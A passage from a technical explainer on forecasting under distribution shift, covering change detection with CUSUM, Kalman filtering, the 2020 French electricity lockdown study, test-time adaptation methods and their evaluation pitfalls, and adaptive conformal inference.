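| 5 | 0.001 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| 27 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.055 |
| 96 | 0.230 | 0.010 | 0.241 |
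| 300 | 2.250 | 0.003 | 2.253 |

If we knew the drift was steady, we could add the missing rise back, as in the earlier rule for trends. The calculation matters when the drift may change speed or direction. Because of the cube root, a drift ten times as fast shortens the best window only to about 6.

Refitting a whole model on recent data involves the same trade-off. In a linear regression with p parameters, the error from noise is about p times as large. If drift adds the same error as before, using 96 parameters raises the best n from 27 to about 124 and makes the smallest total error about 21 times as large. Many updating methods therefore keep most of the model fixed and adjust only a few numbers.

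An abrupt break calls for a different choice of window. Before the break, the level is constant, so the longest window is best. Afterwards, the old values bias the average. Ten steps after a jump of 6, the average of 27 values is still 3.8 too low, a squared error of about 14, compared with 0.1 for the average of the ten new values. After a small jump, though, keeping the old values for a while is better. One step after a jump of 0.5, the 27-value average has a squared error of about 0.27, compared with 1 for the single new value.

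### The delay in detecting a break

The forecaster has to detect a break before it can restart the window there. A standard detector is CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), explained in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021). CUSUM works as follows for independent normal values with variance 1 whose mean may rise from 0 to μ.

1. For each new value x, compute μx − μ²/2. This is the logarithm of how much likelier x is after the change than before it.
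2. Add the result to a running total, and set the total back to zero whenever it becomes negative.
3. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

Before the change, the terms average −μ²/2, so the total stays near zero. Afterwards they average +μ²/2 and the total climbs. A lower threshold triggers the alarm sooner but also causes more false alarms. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the mean rises by 0.1 at step 500. A threshold of 2 triggers an alarm 60 steps later, while a threshold of 1 triggers a false alarm at step 112. The 60-step delay was short by chance, since the delay with a threshold of 2 averages more than 200 steps if the total is at zero when the change occurs.

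Every detector faces this trade-off. If we accept one false alarm every A steps on average, the worst-case average delay is at least about (log A) / D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. In this example, D equals μ²/2, so with A = 1,000 and a shift of one standard deviation, the formula gives 14 steps. CUSUM's actual delay here is lower, about 10 steps, because the formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms. Halving the shift roughly quadruples the delay, whereas reducing false alarms to one in a million steps only doubles it.

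*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same limit. The simplest form of the limit assumes independent values and known distributions before and after the change. In forecasting, the new distribution is rarely known in advance, so detecting the change should take longer.

### Forgetting, filtering and weighting

A rolling refit drops each observation when it reaches a certain age. Exponential forgetting multiplies every old observation's weight by a factor λ at each step. With λ = 0.93, the weighted average has about the same noise and the same lag behind a steady drift as a rolling window of 27 observations. After a jump, it removes 30% of the bias in five steps, compared with 19% for the window. But after 27 steps, the weighted average still has about 14% of the bias, while the window has none.

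A Kalman filter calculates how much weight to give each new observation. It treats the model's coefficients as hidden quantities that take a small random step each period, and it tracks the uncertainty in its estimates of them. In the simplest case, the only coefficient is the level. If the level's random steps have variance 0.01 and the noise has variance 1, the filter settles into moving its estimate 9.5% of the way towards each new value, which is the same as exponential forgetting with λ = 0.905.

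The filter's advantage is that its user can adjust it for a break. If we add 1 to the variance of the level at the date of a jump, the estimate moves 52% of the way to the next value, then 35%, 26% and 21% of the way to the three after that. After these four values, 18% of the bias remains, compared with 67% without the extra variance. If no jump occurred, the first of these corrections raises the squared error of the estimated level from about 0.10 to 0.30.

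Another approach is to run several forecasters and weight them by their total past losses, as in the low-regret method described earlier. This combination can be slow to shift weight when a different forecaster becomes better. If forecaster A's loss is 1 lower than B's at each of the first 100 steps and 1 higher at each step after that, B takes another 100 steps to regain equal weight.

Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025) address this in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*. Their method, later named ELF, combines the forecasts of a frozen pretrained model with those of a linear model that it refits as data arrive. One set of weights for combining the forecasts uses all past losses, another uses only recent ones, and a third weighting selects between the two sets. If the recent weights used the last ten losses, forecaster B would regain equal weight under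 them after five steps. Adding ELF improved the pretrained models' forecasts in every experiment they ran.

### French electricity demand in the 2020 lockdown

When France went into lockdown in March 2020, electricity demand fell and its daily pattern on weekdays came to resemble a Saturday's. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), researchers at the power company EDF, compared ways to update a forecaster in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*.

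The model adds up smooth effects of temperature, time of year and other inputs, including demand one day and one week earlier. Each half-hour of the day has its own model, fitted to data from 2012 to August 2019, so each model gets only one new observation a day. The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand.

| Forecaster | 1 Sept–15 March | 16 March–15 April | 16 April–7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
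| Fixed model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Exponential forgetting | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, told of the break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuned on lockdown data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Weighted combination | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The fixed model's error more than tripled, even though its inputs included the previous day's demand. It had learned how demand usually changes from one day of the week to the next, and those relationships no longer held. Fine-tuning mainly changed the coefficients on past demand, lowering Monday's and raising Saturday's.

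Exponential forgetting and the ordinary Kalman filter had settings suited to slow change. In the first month, exponential forgetting removed only about a quarter of the extra error, and the Kalman filter about a third. The Kalman filter that received the date of the break removed about 60%. The researchers knew the date from the news, so this result doesn't include the delay in detecting a break. They also used observed temperatures instead of forecasts, which makes every error in the table somewhat smaller than it would be in practice.

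A forecaster that treated every day as a Saturday had an error of 6.09% in the first month, worse than the fixed model. But its forecasts were too low while the others were too high, and adding it to the combination cut the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

Updating on French data could not help on the first day of the lockdown, because the data did not yet include any lockdown days. Italy's lockdown had begun a week earlier, so the researchers fine-tuned a similar model on Italian demand and applied the same corrections, rescaled, to the French model. Over the first two days, the corrected French model had a root mean squared error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the fixed model and 2,674 for the Kalman filter with the break. The advantage soon disappeared because Italian demand recovered earlier than French demand.

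### When a target becomes usable

Test-time adaptation means updating a neural forecaster, or a small module attached to it, while it is in use. In image recognition, such methods usually have to work without the right answers, but in forecasting the true values arrive soon after the prediction, as Im and Kwon (2026) point out in *COSA*.

An hourly forecast issued at noon on Monday for the next 24 hours has a complete target only at noon on Tuesday. Some researchers' test programs have trained the model on the whole target after one hour, when 23 of its 24 values didn't yet exist. The next forecast must predict those same 23 values, so the model is tested on values it has already trained on.

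*Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) recommends updating only on targets whose full horizon has passed. With a 720-hour horizon, the first such target that starts after a break is complete 30 days after the break. Four days after the break, a 96-hour lookback already contains only new values, so a model that can infer the new rule from its lookback can respond much sooner than one that needs new parameters.

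TAFAS, introduced in *Battling the Non-stationarity in Time Series Forecasting via Test-time Adaptation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), was the first such method designed for forecasting. It places small adjustable modules before and after a frozen forecaster, and reduces the wait by learning from the part of the target that has already arrived. However, Wang and colleagues found that correcting an old forecast with the new values was generally less accurate than making a fresh forecast with those values in the lookback.

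*Koopman Neural Forecaster for Time Series with Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that first predicts the later part of its lookback from the beginning. The errors are available immediately, and the model uses them to adjust the rule for the real forecast. This method is meant for a break inside the lookback, where no single rule fits the data both before and after it.

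### Does test-time adaptation work?

Papers that propose new adapters report modest gains. Under the strict rule, Wang and colleagues' own method reduced the error of the linear model DLinear on ETTh2 by 1.5% at 96 steps and 6.4% at 720. *DBCM* reports that its method reduced error by an average of 6.2% over 144 settings, compared with 4.1% for TAFAS and 2.6% for PETSA, a similar method with fewer parameters.

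*DBCM* reports one of its largest gains, 25%, for exchange rates forecast 720 days ahead. Wang and colleagues left this horizon out because the test data end before any batch of targets is complete. Updates under their rule couldn't have produced that gain, and the test period is too short to judge forecasts this far ahead.

Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026), in *Training on the Future*, ran four published methods in their original code but released each target only after its 24-step horizon had passed. Of the four, COSA corrects only the forecaster's output, and DynaTTA varies the strength of its updates with the size of the measured shift. The researchers added two simpler methods: ELF, and the median forecast from a bank of least-squares corrections with different rates of forgetting. The table gives the MSE.

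| Forecaster | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity use | Road traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen PatchTST | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.755 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.403 | 1.386 | 0.656 | 4.807 | 0.412 |
| COSA | 1.024 | 1.734 | 0.648 | 5.525 | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.502 | 1.441 | 0.787 | 6.622 | 0.460 |
| DynaTTA | 0.617 | 1.488 | 0.697 | 5.456 | – |
| ELF | 0.562 | 1.065 | 0.610 | – | – |
| Least-squares bank | 0.661 | 1.508 | 0.624 | 4.758 | 0.410 |
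| Last value | 1.801 | 1.120 | 1.043 | 71.836 | 2.574 |

On ETTm1, all four published methods beat the frozen model. On the other datasets, their largest statistically significant gain was 0.5%, and on each one at least one method did significantly worse than the frozen model. On ETTh2, repeating the last value beat the frozen model and all four adapted versions, though not by a statistically significant margin. When targets arrived three horizons late, as they might with slow meter readings, COSA's error on ETTh2 rose to 2.13.

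Fentazi and colleagues also measured how much the faulty test overstates accuracy. On ETTh2, the error of a simple correction that tracks the average error was 83% to 110% higher when the method could not train on future values than when it could. Delay is also the reason they chose a median. With a linear forecaster on ETTh2, picking the correction with the lowest past loss gave an MSE of 2.75, compared with 1.17 for the median, because a correction's failure can be measured only a full horizon later.

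This is the best evidence so far on these methods, but it covers only one network design and one short horizon. In *DBCM*, the gains grew from 4.2% at 96 steps to 8.9% at 720, so a 24-step test may miss the cases where adaptation helps most. The frozen models were also trained on only a quarter of each series, which should have left adaptation plenty of room to improve on them.

Results for pretrained forecasters are similar. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) attached a Kalman filter to Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and TiRex and tested each on five datasets. With immediate access to complete targets, which no real user has, the filter improved 12 of 15 cases. Under two realistic rules for access to targets, it made 29 of 30 cases worse. In their tests, another adapter, ORCA, improved all 12 cases outside the weather data, so adaptation doesn't always fail. Bishi and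 colleagues cite other studies in which adaptation worsened performance, and conclude that only testing can show whether it helps with a given time series.

Some methods avoid the wait by updating without targets. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, predicted whether two American stock funds would rise or fall each day. Their updates trained the network to make confident predictions that stayed the same when the input changed slightly. This significantly increased the network's loss on both funds. A fund's daily direction is almost as hard to predict as a coin toss, so encouraging extra confidence was probably a mistake.

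### Monitoring a forecaster that updates itself

Since updates can do harm, a user might monitor the adapted forecaster's errors and intervene when they grow. Han and colleagues found that such a monitor can raise many false alarms when the forecast targets overlap. Their monitor's guarantee on false alarms requires the error scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. But consecutive 96-step targets share 95 values, so neighbouring scores are closely related. In simulations where nothing changed, at most 3 of 60 runs should have given a false alarm. The monitor gave false alarms in 2 or 3 runs when the targets were separate, and in 58 or 59 when they overlapped.

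Adaptation can also hide a change from the monitor. After a lasting change, the adapter's errors returned to normal within about one horizon, while the frozen model's error scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their usual level. A detector using the frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, while one using the adapter's errors never did. Keeping a frozen copy running gives the monitor a clearer signal and shows whether the updates help.

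### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference, introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), updates the width of a forecaster's prediction intervals without changing the forecaster itself. The user chooses a target α for the fraction of intervals that miss the true value, such as 10%.

1. Collect the sizes of recent forecast errors.
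2. Find the size that a fraction 1 − αₜ of them did not exceed, and extend the interval that far on either side of the forecast. At the start, αₜ equals α.
3. When the true value arrives, set αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ), where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't.

With the step size γ = 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès use, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and widens the next interval. A hit raises αₜ by 0.0005 and narrows the next interval slightly. These changes to αₜ cancel out when one interval in ten misses.

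The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps, αₜ has changed by γ × (αT − number of misses). But αₜ can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the interval is infinitely wide and can't miss, so αₜ rises again, and above 1 the interval is empty and always misses, so αₜ falls. It follows that

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With these settings, the number of misses never differs from 10% of T by more than 181, so over 10,000 steps the share of misses is within 1.81 percentage points of the target. This holds for any sequence, even one an adversary chooses, and for any forecaster, however bad.

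The bound is weak over short periods. It allows 281 misses in 1,000 steps, even if they are all consecutive. If every error after a break is larger than any in the collection, and the collection stays fixed, αₜ falls below zero only after 23 misses in a row. Replacing the oldest of 1,250 errors with the newest at each step reduces this to about 19. A step size of 0.05 would reduce it to three, but each miss would then lower αₜ by 4.5 percentage points, making the intervals erratic.

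Good coverage also doesn't guarantee useful intervals. A method that gives an infinitely wide interval on nine of every ten days and an empty one on the tenth covers 90% of any series.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices. With αₜ fixed at 10%, the intervals for the American mortgage company Fannie Mae missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive intervals stayed near 90% coverage. But they averaged coverage over 500 trading days at a time, so 20 misses in a row would lower it by less than four percentage points. The test therefore shows that the method recovers from a break, but not how it performs in the first few weeks after one.

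Later versions are designed to shorten this period. Gibbs and Candès developed one that runs several step sizes at once and gives more weight to those that have worked well recently. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) proves bounds for it over shorter periods, without requiring the user to know the size of the shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also updates the past errors, so the intervals no longer depend on errors from an outdated model. The update rule for αₜ stays the same, so the long-run guarantee still holds. Both versions still need some data from after a break before they can respond to it.
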